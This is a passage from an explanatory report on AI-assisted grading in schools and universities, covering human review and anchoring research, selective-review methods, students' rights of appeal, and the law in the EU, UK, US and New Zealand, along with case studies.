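4. **Set the score aside and decide on the rest.** If the other evidence would not support a finding by itself, she drops the matter, deletes the flag and marks the essay normally. If it would, a colleague who did not make the accusation decides, and Daniel can use the school's appeal process.

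| Evidence | What may suggest AI use | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Version history | The whole essay appears in one paste | He wrote it in another program |
| Quotations | A line that is not in *Macbeth* | He copied it from a faulty study guide |
| Earlier work | A sudden change in style | A tutor helped, or he had more time |
| Conversation | He cannot explain his main point | He is nervous, or wrote it weeks ago |

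A case reviewed by the Office of the Independent Adjudicator, which handles student complaints in England and Wales, shows why drafts matter. According to its *Case Summaries*, a university did not consider any notes or earlier versions in an international student's case, although its own procedures said it would ask accused students for them. It also did not consider whether Turnitin might be less reliable for non-native speakers. The adjudicator recommended that the university consider the allegations afresh. If doubt remains in a school, the teacher can ask for a short supervised piece on the same subject, as long as she allows for nerves and gives Daniel his usual accommodations.

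Risk alerts should be handled in a different order from cheating flags. An alert about possible self-harm should go the same day to the school's counsellor or safeguarding lead, who reads the original text, since it may be a story or an essay about *Romeo and Juliet*. Unless there is immediate danger, someone the student trusts then talks to them privately before the school takes any further step. For a dropout alert, the teacher first checks the attendance and marks behind it, then asks the student what is getting in the way. The alert may lead to an offer of tutoring or help with transport, but not to easier classes or a warning to next year's teachers. It should expire at the end of term, so that a bad autumn does not count against the student the next year.

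## Reviewing the AI's output before it reaches the student

A cheating flag prompts a teacher to look again at an essay. Most AI output comes with no such warning, so almost all guidance relies on human review, in which a teacher checks the output and can change or reject it before it takes effect. Daniel's teacher did check the AI's output, but she changed only one word of the comment and copied the 13 into the gradebook unchanged.

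The teacher's check protects Daniel only if she judges the essay for herself and changes the mark when she disagrees with it. In nearly half of the grading conversations in Anthropic's logs, the user handed the task over to the model, so this check may be the only time a person judges the work.

### How a check can fail

If a teacher sees the AI's suggested mark of 13 before she reads the essay, her own mark may stay close to it, a tendency psychologists call anchoring. Suppose she would have given the essay 16 on her own. With the 13 on the screen, she looks for weaknesses that would justify it, finds a few and settles on 14. She has read the essay and raised the mark, but it is still two marks too low by her own standard.

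A teacher may also have too little time to review the AI's output. Copeland (2026), in *The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback*, calculates that marking 50 essays of 1,500 words, with 200 words of feedback on each, means working through 85,000 words. Just reading the essays takes five hours at 250 words a minute, so a teacher who approves all 50 marks in one hour has not read all the essays in full.

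The AI's comment can make its mark look better justified than it is. A comment that praises particular quotations seems to be based on a careful reading of the whole essay, but if the AI marked the same essay again, it might give a different mark with an equally fluent justification.

Careful reading also helps little with errors that don't show up in any single paper, such as marking a whole class 2 marks low. To catch those, the school needs the anchor sets and group tests described earlier.

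### Experiments on teachers who see an AI's mark

The trial that would measure anchoring most directly seems to have no published results yet. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali registered *Teacher Biases and AI* (2026) in January, with fieldwork due to end on 10 July. They planned for 3,000 teachers to each mark one real handwritten script. A third of the teachers would work without AI, a third could consult an ordinary chatbot, and a third would get an assistant designed to give either fair or harsh guidance. The name on the script would also vary, so the trial could show whether AI narrows or widens the gaps in marks that names cause. On 21 August, Monash University's *AI blind spot* (2026) still listed that question among future projects.

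*How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2025) describes another registered trial, which would test whether a short explanation helps about 1,500 teachers tell good AI marks from bad ones. The trial also seems to have no published results.

The same three researchers have completed one experiment, *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (2026). In it, 1,339 Greek teachers each re-marked a piece of student work that already had a deliberately wrong score of 5 out of 10. Four of the five answers were correct in one version, which deserved an 8, and only one was correct in the other, which deserved a 2. A label attributed the 5 to either a colleague or an AI grading system. A checklist showed which answers were right, so teachers could find the fair mark by counting.

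When the 5 was too harsh, the teachers' own marks were on average 1.39 points from the fair mark if the label named a colleague and 1.59 points if it named an AI. The paper's headline figure, a 22% larger gap for AI, comes from a regression estimate of 0.30 points, while the raw averages differ by 0.20 points, or 14%. When the 5 was too generous, the label made no significant difference.

The size of both averages matters more to a student than the difference between them. A teacher who left the harsh score alone would have been off by 3 points, so roughly half of the error remained after the check, whoever had supposedly given the score. Anchoring is a likely reason. But no group marked the same work without a suggested score, so some teachers may have thought that one wrong answer should lose a student more than 2 points. The trial registered in January includes a group without AI.

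It is less clear why teachers deferred more to a harsh AI. Goulas and colleagues attribute over half of the effect to how able and responsible the AI grader seemed. That is hard to reconcile with their finding that, on average, teachers rated the AI lower than a human colleague in both versions. *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the pattern was strongest among teachers who were younger, more educated and more confident with technology. A school therefore can't assume that staff who distrust AI, or who know it well, will review its output carefully.

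The experiment was also easier than real marking. Each teacher checked one piece of work with the right answers pointed out, whereas Daniel's teacher has thirty essays, no answer key and a Monday deadline. Dolan notes that the ambiguity of real marking could make teachers rely on the AI more or push them to think for themselves.

Research outside education has found that reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and ignore good advice. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that giving radiologists an AI's predictions did not improve their performance on average, partly because the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. The researchers concluded that it is usually better to give a case to either the radiologist or the AI than to a radiologist assisted by AI. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment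 in which people gave AI predictions too little weight and also made less effort when the AI was confident. Adding a reviewer therefore does not guarantee a better result than the AI or the human would reach alone.

### What teachers describe

Most evidence from ordinary classrooms comes from teachers describing their own reviewing. *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combines surveys, interviews and usage logs from 19 teachers in Washington State who tried the school platform Colleague AI. Students submitted 936 pieces of work, and the AI graded a median of 92%.

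The teachers generally valued the comments and distrusted the scores. A marine biology teacher set a 10-point task and found that the tool had marked some students out of 20. An engineering teacher saw that the tool had deducted points for things not in the rubric. In an English class, students asked why such positive feedback came with such a low score. *AI as a Teaching Partner* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2025) reports on the same pilot and says that teachers used the AI for a first pass and kept the final say over grades.

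These accounts show that teachers catch conspicuous errors, such as a score out of the wrong total. The pilot did not test whether seeing a plausible AI score of 13 would lead a teacher who would otherwise have given 16 to give a lower score. Some of the researchers also work for the company behind the platform.

### Four ways to arrange the review

Suppose a teacher who marks essays by hand spends 6 minutes reading each essay, 2 minutes deciding on a mark and 2 minutes writing a comment. A class of 30 takes her five hours. The table compares four arrangements using these invented figures.

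| Arrangement | Time for 30 essays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI first: she reads each essay with the AI's mark and comment in front of her, and checks them for 1 minute | 3.5 hours | Anchoring |
| Teacher first: she reads and marks, then spends 1 minute editing the AI's comment | 4.5 hours | Little time saved |
| Double marking: she and the AI mark separately, and a colleague spends 8 minutes on each of 6 disagreements | 5.8 hours | Misses errors that she and the AI share |
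| Selected papers: she marks 15 essays by hand and accepts the AI's results for the rest | 2.5 hours | Nobody reads half the class's work |

Reading takes up most of the time, so an AI-first check can save more than two hours on this class only if the teacher reads less.

A teacher can avoid anchoring on the AI's mark by recording her own before she opens it. If she only keeps her mark in her head, she may revise it without noticing. She can still use the AI to draft the comment once she has decided what the comment should tell the student.

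Double marking can also catch the teacher's mistakes. *Assessing instructor-AI cooperation for grading essay-type questions in an introductory sociology course* (2025) compares human and GPT marks on 70 exams, each with six essay questions, to look for such mistakes. The colleague who settles a disagreement should see both marks without knowing which is the AI's, since the Greek experiment suggests that the label can affect the outcome. Double marking with AI takes longer than a teacher marking alone, but far less time than having two teachers mark every essay. It suits work that counts towards a final grade.

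### Reviewing only selected papers

Selective review could save the most work, but it needs a rule for choosing which papers a person reads. Researchers at ETH Zurich have tested several such rules on real exams.

In *Artificial-Intelligence Grading Assistance for Handwritten Components of a Calculus Exam*, Kortemeyer, Caspar and Horica (2025) had GPT-5 mark the written answers of 342 students, which teaching assistants had already marked against the same 18 rubric items. Without any human review, GPT-5's totals had an R² of 0.85 with the assistants' totals, meaning that a straight-line relationship with one set accounts for 85% of the variation in the other. R² does not show whether one marker was harsher than the other by a constant amount.

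The researchers then used a statistical model to predict how likely each student was to earn each item:

p = 1 / [1 + exp(−a(θ − b))]

Here θ is the student's ability, b is the difficulty of the item, and a is how sharply the item separates strong students from weak ones. If s is the AI's score for the item, from 0 to 1, the risk of accepting it is |s − p|. The system accepts scores whose risk is below a chosen limit and sends the others to a person.

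On an item with a = 1.5 and b = 0, a strong student with θ = 1 has a predicted probability of 0.82 of answering correctly. If the AI gives this student a 0, the risk is 0.82 and a person checks the answer. A weak student with θ = −1 has a probability of 0.18, so a 0 from the AI has a risk of 0.18. That is below a limit of 0.2, so nobody checks the answer or finds out if the AI misread a correct one. The ability estimates also come from the AI's marks, so if it misreads a student's handwriting throughout, the student will look weak and the wrong zeros will fit the low estimate.

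The stricter setting closes this gap by also sending a person almost every answer that the AI gave no credit. The hours in the table are based on an invented figure of 20 seconds for each of the 6,156 decisions.

| Setting | Left to humans | R² | Human marking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | None | 0.85 | None |
| Risk limit of 0.3 | 19% | 0.89 | 6.5 hours |
| Risk limit of 0.2, and almost all zeros to a person | About 70% | 0.95 | 24 hours |
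| All by hand | 100% | Not applicable | 34 hours |

Under the stricter setting, the assistants save about 10 of 34 hours. The saving falls to about 4 hours if the answers they get take 25% longer than average because they include the illegible and ambiguous ones. Scanning the booklets may use up those 4 hours. But many students skipped questions, and a blank page takes only a moment to check.

Kortemeyer and colleagues could calculate R² for each setting only because assistants had marked every paper by hand. A school would have to mark at least one full set the same way to find out which setting gives an R² of 0.95 on its own exam.

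An earlier ETH study used a simpler criterion. Kortemeyer, Nöhl and Onishchuk (2024), in *Grading Assistance for a Handwritten Thermodynamics Exam using Artificial Intelligence*, tested GPT-4, now long obsolete, on the papers of 252 engineering students. About 95% of the students whom the AI passed had really passed, but the AI passed only half of those who should have. Those percentages correspond to these numbers of students:

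| | Passed by assistants | Failed by assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Passed by AI | 89 | 5 |
| Failed by AI | 90 | 68 |

A university could accept the AI's passes and have people mark the rest. People would still mark 158 papers (63%), and five students who should have failed would pass. The 37% reduction in marking applies only if the university needs no more than a pass or fail result. The AI's exam totals had an R² of just 0.46 with the assistants' totals, so a person would still need to determine grades for the 94 students the AI passed.

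Preparing the papers also took considerable work. Students had brought their own paper, so the researchers had to put pages in order, turn some the right way up and mark where each problem began. Removing names was needed only for the study, but a school would have to do the rest unless it supplied standard answer sheets. In another ETH study of a thermodynamics exam, *Assessing Confidence in AI-Assisted Grading of Physics Exams through Psychometrics* (2024), the AI marked every answer ten times, which cost $7 per exam in total, about as much as paying assistants. Prices have changed since then, and the study suggests that ten runs may have been excessive.

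More recent systems leave less to humans, but errors still get through. *Large Scale AI Grading of Handwritten Physics Assessments* (2026) used the AI's confidence ratings and review flags on 1,898 question parts from a physics olympiad. Accepting the AI's score for every part with high confidence and no flag would have left only 174 parts to examiners. On 87 (5%) of the 1,724 accepted parts, the AI's score was more than a point away from the official score. If errors were independent, a student with ten accepted parts would have about a 40% chance of at least one such error.

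No rule for selecting which papers to review is dependable enough to use unchecked. *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (2026) identifies a main obstacle to wider use as the lack of a systematic method for deciding when a person should step in. Until such a method exists, a teacher should read every fail, every borderline paper, and a random sample of the rest. The sample has to be fairly large, because even if she finds no serious error in 30 accepted papers, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 10%.

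### A trial of AI in lesson preparation

Schools usually justify AI by the time it saves teachers, but saving that time may harm students. *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, by Sungu, Lira and Duckworth, reports one of the first randomized trials of teachers' AI use in real classrooms. The trial involved 193 teachers and more than 2,800 students at a chain of private schools in Turkey, according to *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price* (Barshay, 2026). For ten weeks in spring 2025, randomly selected teachers had a customized ChatGPT-based assistant, while the others taught as usual.

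Students whose teachers had the assistant found their classes less enjoyable, less interesting and less important. Their intrinsic motivation fell by 0.11 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to about the 46th percentile. Average achievement did not change, but confidence and external exam scores fell among students whose teachers' classes had done worse before the trial.

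The trial mainly covered lecture notes, syllabuses, exercises and exams, so it is not evidence about AI marking or feedback. Teachers in the comparison group could also use other AI tools, so the result concerns this assistant rather than AI in general. Sungu suspects that stronger teachers revised the AI's drafts while weaker ones used them as they were. That would make review the deciding factor, but this is still a guess because the researchers did not observe lessons or analyse the materials.

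### Signs that review has become nominal

A school can measure whether its teachers' checks change anything.

| Measure | How to get it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Share of marks changed | Compare the AI's marks with the final ones | Far fewer changes than independent marking would lead to |
| Time per paper | Platform logs, or a teacher timing one class set | Less time than it takes to read the work |
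| Response to planted errors | Old essays with deliberately wrong marks | Final marks stay close to the wrong ones |

The share of marks that teachers change means little without a baseline, because a careful teacher may have nothing to correct on a multiple-choice quiz. For essays, the school can get a baseline from work that a teacher and the AI marked separately. If they differed by 2 marks or more on 9 of 30 essays, but the teacher changes only 1 mark in 30 by that much when she sees the AI's mark first, chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. The count should include changes to marks and substantive advice but not to wording, or Daniel's comment would look reviewed because his teacher changed a single word.

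A school can estimate the minimum time a review should take by dividing the length of the work by a fast reading speed. At 250 words a minute, a 1,000-word essay takes 4 minutes, so a median of 40 seconds between opening and approving a result suggests that the teacher isn't reading the essays. The median is a better measure than the average because one long break can distort an average. A teacher who read the essays on paper beforehand will also have a low median, so a low figure is a reason to ask her about it but doesn't prove that she skipped the reading.

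Planted papers give the most direct evidence. A department can take essays from its anchor set, for which two teachers have already agreed a mark, and show reviewers an AI mark that is 3 too low or 3 too high. It should use both directions, since the Greek teachers treated harsh and generous errors differently. The share of the error that remains is

(final mark − agreed mark) / (planted mark − agreed mark)

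If the agreed mark is 14, the planted mark is 11 and the final mark is 12.5, half of the error remains and the result is 0.5. A result of 0 means the teacher fully corrected the mark, and 1 means she left it unchanged.

Reviewers should know that the school plants papers, though not which ones, and the school must keep the planted marks out of real students' records. Ten planted papers are too few to judge a teacher. A teacher who corrects 4 of 10 could have a true rate from 12% to 74%, and even 12 of 30 leaves a range of 23% to 59%. The department should therefore combine its teachers' results and use them to judge the review arrangement rather than individual teachers.

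If teachers miss many of the planted errors, the school can ask its vendor to hide the AI's mark until the teacher has entered her own. To test whether this helps, the school can hide the AI's mark on a random half of the essays and compare how much the teachers' marks differ from the AI's in each half. If they typically differ by 1.8 marks when the AI's mark is hidden and by 0.5 when it is visible, seeing the AI's mark is pulling teachers' marks toward it.

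## Informing students, hearing appeals and assigning responsibility

If a teacher's check misses an error, the student is the next person who might catch it. Daniel can catch it only if he knows that software suggested his mark of 13, can find out what the prompt contained, and can reach someone with the power to change the mark.

### From the classroom to the developer

Suppose Daniel thinks his essay deserved a 16 and asks his teacher about it. She has the essay, the rubric and, unless she deleted it, the chat with the word "lazy" in the prompt. She can reread and regrade the essay, but she can't say why the model produced a 13. She could get some evidence of whether the remark affected the grade by running the essay ten times with it and ten times without it. If she used ChatGPT for Teachers, relying on the 13 may also have broken OpenAI's terms.

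Daniel's parents then complain to the school. The school has the gradebook, its AI policy and a list of approved tools, but it can read the chat only if it manages the teacher's account. It can explain its rules, order a second marking and change the mark. The teacher works for the school, so the school must still answer the family even if the vendor disclaims responsibility.

If the logs still exist, the vendor can tell which hidden instructions and model version its product used that day. MagicSchool's outside AI providers keep data for 30 days at most, so part of the record may already be gone when a complaint is made in the sixth week. The vendor's contract is with the district, and Daniel has no rights under it. Such contracts commonly make the customer responsible for checking the output.

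The model developer knows how it trained and tested the model but knows nothing about Daniel. Its engineers could not reliably explain, from the model's billions of internal numbers, why it produced a 13 instead of a 14. In their consumer terms, chatbot companies typically warn that output may be wrong, tell users to check it and cap their own liability at a small sum.

A student in the EU or the UK could get further by asking for the records. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that a candidate's exam answers and the examiner's comments on them are the candidate's personal data. By the same reasoning, a prompt that calls a named student lazy is that student's personal data, so the student could ask the school for a copy. The school would normally have a month to reply.

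### Accountability gaps

An accountability gap exists when no party has both the knowledge to explain a harm and the duty to answer for it. There is no such gap for Daniel's single mark, because his teacher can reread the essay and the school has to deal with his complaint. Gaps arise when an error cannot be detected from any one paper.

| Harm | Who could know | Who has to answer to the student | Gap |
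|---|---|---|---|
| One essay gets 13 instead of 16 | Teacher, by rereading it | Teacher and school | No |
| A new model version lowers every mark by 2 | Vendor, which knows when the version changed | School, which may not know that it changed | Yes |
| A model marks one dialect slightly low in hundreds of schools | Vendor or developer, if either tests for it | Each school, which sees only a few cases | Yes |

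The second row is realistic, since one version change in Sunkavalli's audit had a larger effect. A student who fails because of an effect like this can appeal, but a conscientious teacher may correct that one mark without suspecting that the rest of the class has the same problem.

A district can use its contract with the vendor to get much of the knowledge a school needs to carry out its duty to students. The contract can require the vendor to announce version changes in advance, keep logs until the deadline for appeals has passed, share the results of its group comparisons and help investigate complaints. A legislature can also place a duty directly on the companies that already have this knowledge.

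Without either, the teacher tends to get the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a system they barely control. In *Educators concerned as Govt u-turns on AI* (Cunningham, 2025), Kathryn MacCallum, who studies digital education at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, raised a similar worry that her country's guidance for schools puts a lot of responsibility on teachers to understand and oversee the tools. Daniel's teacher should answer for typing "lazy" and for not rereading the essay, but she can hardly be held responsible for a version change that nobody told her about.

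### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, including several used in education. The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* gives examples of what does and does not count as high-risk.

| Use | High-risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing grades for work that counts towards a final evaluation | Yes | Affects the final evaluation |
| Writing end-of-unit reports that teachers later use to decide grades | Yes | Affects the final evaluation indirectly |
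| Recommending a special education placement | Yes | Affects which education the student gets |
| Averaging existing grades by their weights | No | Narrow procedural task |
| Checking a teacher's exam paper for ambiguous wording | No | Improves work a person has finished |
| Flagging a change in how a teacher grades | No | Finds patterns for a person to investigate |
| Adapting materials for a student with dyslexia, without affecting grades | No | Outside the category |
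| Checking homework for plagiarism against a database | No | Outside the category, since nobody is monitoring a test |

A system that proposes grades is high-risk under the Act, even if a teacher can reject them. The Act exempts preparatory tasks, but the Commission's examples are much further removed from the decision, such as indexing and translating application documents or generating questions for a teacher to ask before assessing a student. None of the exemptions apply to a system that profiles people, meaning that it automatically evaluates personal characteristics such as behaviour or performance.

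For high-risk systems, the Act sets duties that bear directly on Daniel's complaint:

- **Oversight.** Article 14 requires a design that lets the people in charge understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias and override the output. Under Article 26, the school must give this job to people with the competence, training and authority to do it.
- **Records.** The school must keep the logs under its control for at least six months.
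- **Notice.** The school must tell people that it is using a high-risk system to make decisions about them or to help make them.
- **Explanation.** Article 86 lets a person who is significantly and adversely affected ask for the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in July, amended the Act, partly because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives 2 December 2027 as the new start date for the duties on high-risk uses like education. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the duties the summary lists as delayed. But it depends on the delayed rules about what counts as high-risk, so a student probably cannot rely on it before that date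 either. The amendment also weakened a duty that already applied. Schools and companies must now take measures to help their staff understand AI, but they no longer have to ensure that staff do.

General chatbots are harder to classify, because whether a system is high-risk depends largely on the purpose its provider intends. Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus* explains that, under the Commission's draft guidance, the provider of a multi-purpose system should exclude high-risk uses consistently in its documentation, marketing and contracts. Otherwise, it takes on the high-risk duties itself. A company could therefore forbid grading in its terms and do nothing more. If a school grades with the chatbot anyway, it can become the provider under Article 25, because it has changed the system's purpose. The school would then be responsible for technical documentation and risk management,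 even though it knows almost nothing about the model and the developer has the necessary knowledge.

### When a score is already a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the European data protection law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply if the person explicitly consents, a contract requires such a decision or the law authorizes it. Where the basis is consent or a contract, the person can still demand human intervention, express their view and contest the result.

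In *SCHUFA*, the Court of Justice held in December 2023 that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated the probability that people would repay their debts and sold the scores to lenders. It argued that only the lenders made decisions. A school could similarly argue that its teachers make the decisions and the software only makes suggestions.

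The court reasoned in part that there would be an accountability gap if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision. The rejected customer would have to ask the lender for an explanation, but the lender generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA would know, but it would have no duty to explain.

By analogy, a 13 that a teacher copies into the gradebook without reading the essay could be an automated decision, even though she entered it herself. The analogy has limits. A mark on one essay may not affect a student as seriously as a refused loan, though a final grade that decides a university place probably does. The teacher and the software also serve the same school, while SCHUFA and the lenders were separate companies.

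The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22 with new rules that have applied since February 2026. These rules depend on whether a significant decision had "meaningful human involvement". If it had none, the school may usually still make the decision, but it must inform the person, let them make representations, provide human intervention on request and let them contest the result. The rules are stricter when a decision uses special category data such as health information, so typing "dyslexia" into the prompt can change what the law allows. A teacher who recorded her own marks first could easily show meaningful involvement, but she would struggle to do so if she had approved thirty marks in less time than it takes to read one essay.

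### Contesting a grade in the United States

American privacy law gives families access to records but little help with a grade they think is unfair. Under FERPA, Daniel's parents can inspect his education records within 45 days of asking, and can ask the school to correct anything inaccurate or misleading. Courts and the Department of Education apply the right to request corrections to how a school recorded a grade, not to whether the student deserved it. His parents could use FERPA to correct the grade if the teacher decided on 16 and typed 13, but not if she accepted the AI's 13.

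Families may find it easier to get access to the chat itself. FERPA excludes a teacher's private notes from the records families can inspect, but only if she uses them as a personal memory aid and shares them with nobody except a temporary substitute. A prompt sent to a software company fits that exclusion poorly. However, the Supreme Court held in *Gonzaga University v. Doe* (2002) that families cannot sue to enforce FERPA.

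Civil rights law bars schools that receive federal funds from discriminating by race, sex or disability. If a model marks students down for their dialect and no one intended it to, the result is difficult to challenge as racial discrimination, because *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) limits private lawsuits over race to intentional discrimination. Federal agencies could act on unintended effects, but an April 2025 executive order directed them to give such cases low priority.

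Disability law gives Daniel a stronger claim. If his IEP requires teachers to ignore spelling and the chatbot deducts marks for it, the school is still responsible for not following the plan. His parents can file a complaint with the state or ask for a hearing.

State laws on when a grade is final were written for human teachers. In California, the grade a teacher determines is final unless there was a clerical or mechanical mistake, fraud, bad faith or incompetency. Texas lets a school board change a grade that is arbitrary, erroneous or inconsistent with the district's grading policy. A family in California could argue that the teacher never determined the 13, and a family in Texas could argue that a mark that changes from run to run is arbitrary. Newer AI laws do not necessarily help. Ohio required every district to adopt an AI policy by July 2026, but a policy can regulate the use of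 AI without giving students a right to challenge a mark.

### Whether an AI's mark is academic judgement

British universities have a strong defence against complaints about marks. The Higher Education Act 2004 bars the Office of the Independent Adjudicator from reviewing academic judgement. A student can complain that the university lost an essay or broke its own rules, but not that an essay marked 58 deserved a 65.

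Jim Dickinson argued in *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (Wonkhe, October 2026) that AI marking may weaken the academic judgement defence. The adjudicator defines academic judgement as a judgement on a matter where an academic expert's opinion is essential. Dickinson infers that the protection depends on an expert having looked at the work and formed a view. Whether an expert did so is a question of fact, which the adjudicator can review.

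People usually reply that the judgement is the academic's if an academic checks the AI's mark and signs it off. Dickinson doubts this because the AI's mark can anchor the academic's judgement. He also cites a warning from Ofqual, England's exam regulator, that a checking process can let people skip the thinking that marking requires.

A better defence of AI marking is that universities have long let machines mark multiple-choice tests, where the academic exercises judgement by writing the answer key. That works when the key determines the mark for every answer. An essay rubric leaves much of the interpretation to whoever applies it, so writing the rubric is only part of the judgement.

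The adjudicator has dealt with one related complaint, from an MBA student who believed that AI had written the feedback on a dissertation. The university denied it, and the adjudicator found it reasonable to give more weight to the marker's account than to a detection tool. That case depended on whether the marker had used AI. A case in which the marker admits using it will be harder to decide. Dickinson's argument seems right for a mark that nobody re-examined, but weak for one that the academic decided before seeing the AI's. This is another reason to have teachers record their own marks first.

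School qualifications have a firmer rule. Ofqual's *Principles of AI use in marking* restates that exam boards may not use AI as the sole means of determining a student's mark. The rule doesn't specify how much a person must do for AI not to count as the sole means.

### England's exam grades in 2020

The best-known protest against automated grades was over a statistical formula, not a language model. When the pandemic closed English schools in 2020, the government cancelled that summer's exams. Teachers submitted the grade they expected each student to get and ranked the students in each subject. Ofqual feared that the teachers' grades would be too generous, so it used the formula to set how many of each grade a school could award.

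For the share of A-level students at a school with grade A or above, the formula was in essence

share = C + r(q − p)

Here C is the school's share in recent years, q is the share predicted from this year's students' earlier exam results, p is the share predicted in the same way for the school's previous students, and r is the proportion of this year's students with earlier results on file. Suppose C is 10%, q is 20%, p is 15% and r is 0.8. The school's share is then 10% + 0.8 × 5%, or 14%, which is about three students in a class of 20. The three students whom the teacher ranked highest got at least an A, and the fourth did not, however good her work was.

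On 13 August 2020, students learned that the process had lowered about 39% of A-level grades from what their teachers had submitted. Strong students at schools with weak past results were especially at risk of being marked down. The formula was too unreliable for very small classes, so Ofqual relied on the teachers' grades there. Private schools had more such classes, and their share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points, compared with 2.0 points at comprehensive schools.

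Students could not appeal against their teacher's ranking or have anyone assess their work. Only the school could appeal a result, mainly over wrong data or a procedural mistake. After protests and threats of legal action, the government and Ofqual abandoned the formula on 17 August and gave students the teacher's grade or the calculated one, whichever was higher. The share of A and A* grades rose to about 38%, from 25% the year before, so Ofqual had been right to fear generous marking.

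Ofqual had published the formula, and anyone with the data could work out why a student got a B. The main problem was the explanation itself, which concerned other students at the same school in earlier years. An explanation of an AI's mark would help Daniel only if it was based on his essay and he could take it to someone who could change the result.

### New Zealand's AI-marked writing test

New Zealand has used AI to mark a national writing test since 2025. Students must meet the literacy standard to get the main school qualification. NZQA's *AI marking for Literacy Writing assessments* explains that the qualifications authority wanted faster results so that schools could help students before their next attempt. In 2025, AI and other changes brought the results forward by 3.5 to 4.5 weeks.

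The authority also uses human markers where an error would matter most. In the May 2025 round, according to NZQA, they marked 20,128 responses, over 36% of the total, without seeing the AI's scores. They covered responses near the pass boundary and those for which the model had low confidence. If the two marks differed, the human mark was used.

For the May 2026 round, the authority selected about 16,500 scripts, or 30%, for human marking. Dong and Darr (2026), in *NZQA Automated Text Scoring (ATS) review*, compared the AI and human scores and found that the totals were within 1 point of each other, out of 16, on 84.5% of responses. This rate does not describe the whole test, because the authority had deliberately chosen difficult and borderline scripts.

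Dong and Darr found no substantial difference in how the AI treated groups of students, with all measured differences below 0.06 of a point. But the small differences were consistent. In all four writing tasks, the average gap between Pacific students and others was between a fifth and two fifths larger in the AI's marking than in the human markers'. The AI also widened the gap between schools facing more and fewer socioeconomic barriers in every task. These shifts would change few results, especially if people mark the borderline scripts, but they are worth monitoring.

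Dong and Darr also suggest that the authority could mark fewer borderline scripts by hand, or replace blind marking with human review of the AI's scores. The Greek experiment suggests that reviewers would anchor on those scores, so it would be safer to keep blind marking but use it on fewer scripts.

The secondary teachers' union, the PPTA, objects to AI replacing teachers' judgement. Its president, Chris Abercrombie, told Cunningham that human oversight is essential, that students should know when AI marks their work and that some do not want a machine to do it. In Heather du Plessis-Allan Drive's *Chris Abercrombie*, he also doubted that AI can work out what a struggling writer is trying to say. NZQA responds in *Embracing AI in student assessments* that it will not replace its subject specialists with AI and will extend AI marking only where AI does at least as well as people.

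The two sides disagree more about future uses of AI marking than about the existing test. In 2025 the education minister suggested that AI could mark all school assessments by 2030, while the ministry's guidance discouraged teachers from using it for marks that count. These positions are more consistent than they sound, because the writing test has a narrow standard, a model trained for it, thousands of human marks for comparison and published outside reviews. A teacher using a chatbot to mark thirty *Macbeth* essays has none of these safeguards. NZQA noted that the tightly defined standard makes the test better suited to AI than ordinary exams.

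### What students say and what they choose

Students surveyed about AI marking in general tend to oppose it. Dickinson calls them "vehemently opposed" but gives their answers little weight, because the questions seldom specify what kind of marking, whether a person is involved or what the money saved would pay for. The Tertiary Education Union's *TEU Auckland university members claim for AI protections in bargaining* (2026) reports that students feel short-changed if AI designs and marks a course. A lecturer made the remark during pay and conditions talks, so it is second-hand evidence from an interested party.

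Students responded differently to an actual request for consent. In the Saudi computer graphics course, AlGhamdi asked students whether Claude could grade their midterm exam. Sixty students (about four in five) agreed, 13 declined and three did not return the form. Some may have felt uncomfortable refusing because AlGhamdi would decide their course grades, and the result comes from only one course in a technical subject. Even so, the 13 refusals show that students had a real choice, and the result suggests that many students will accept AI grading if they know who is using it and for what.

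Letting students opt out creates a fairness problem. If the AI marks 1 point lower than the teacher, students who opt out gain a point. The teacher can avoid this by marking everyone's work herself first and using the AI only for a second opinion or a draft comment. Opting out then changes how a student gets feedback, but the teacher still marks everyone to the same standard.

### Whether disclosure lowers trust

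Teachers who fear losing trust if they disclose their use of AI have some evidence for that fear. In *The transparency dilemma* (2025), Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann ran 13 experiments on people who disclosed using AI at work. In one, students trusted a professor less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading. The loss persisted when the disclosure was worded differently. But trust fell further when someone else exposed the use of AI than when the person admitted it.

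Even a teacher who cared only about her reputation would therefore gain from secrecy only if discovery were unlikely. With 140 students a year and comments that may share stock phrases, she can't safely assume that. Some of the loss of trust may also be deserved. A student who learns that nobody read the essay can reasonably trust the mark less, and the teacher can address this by reading the essay.

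The stronger reason for telling students is that they cannot contest something they don't know about, so notices should cover marks, flags and plans. If a school also attached notices to every worksheet, students would learn to ignore them.

### A notice and an appeal route

A notice should reach students before they hand in the work, while they can still ask questions. Times Higher Education published advice that students can get a summary, with full details available to the department and outside examiners. The British Council (2026) advises teachers to disclose AI-assisted grading in official records and reports too, which helps if a question comes up a year later. Daniel's teacher could write:

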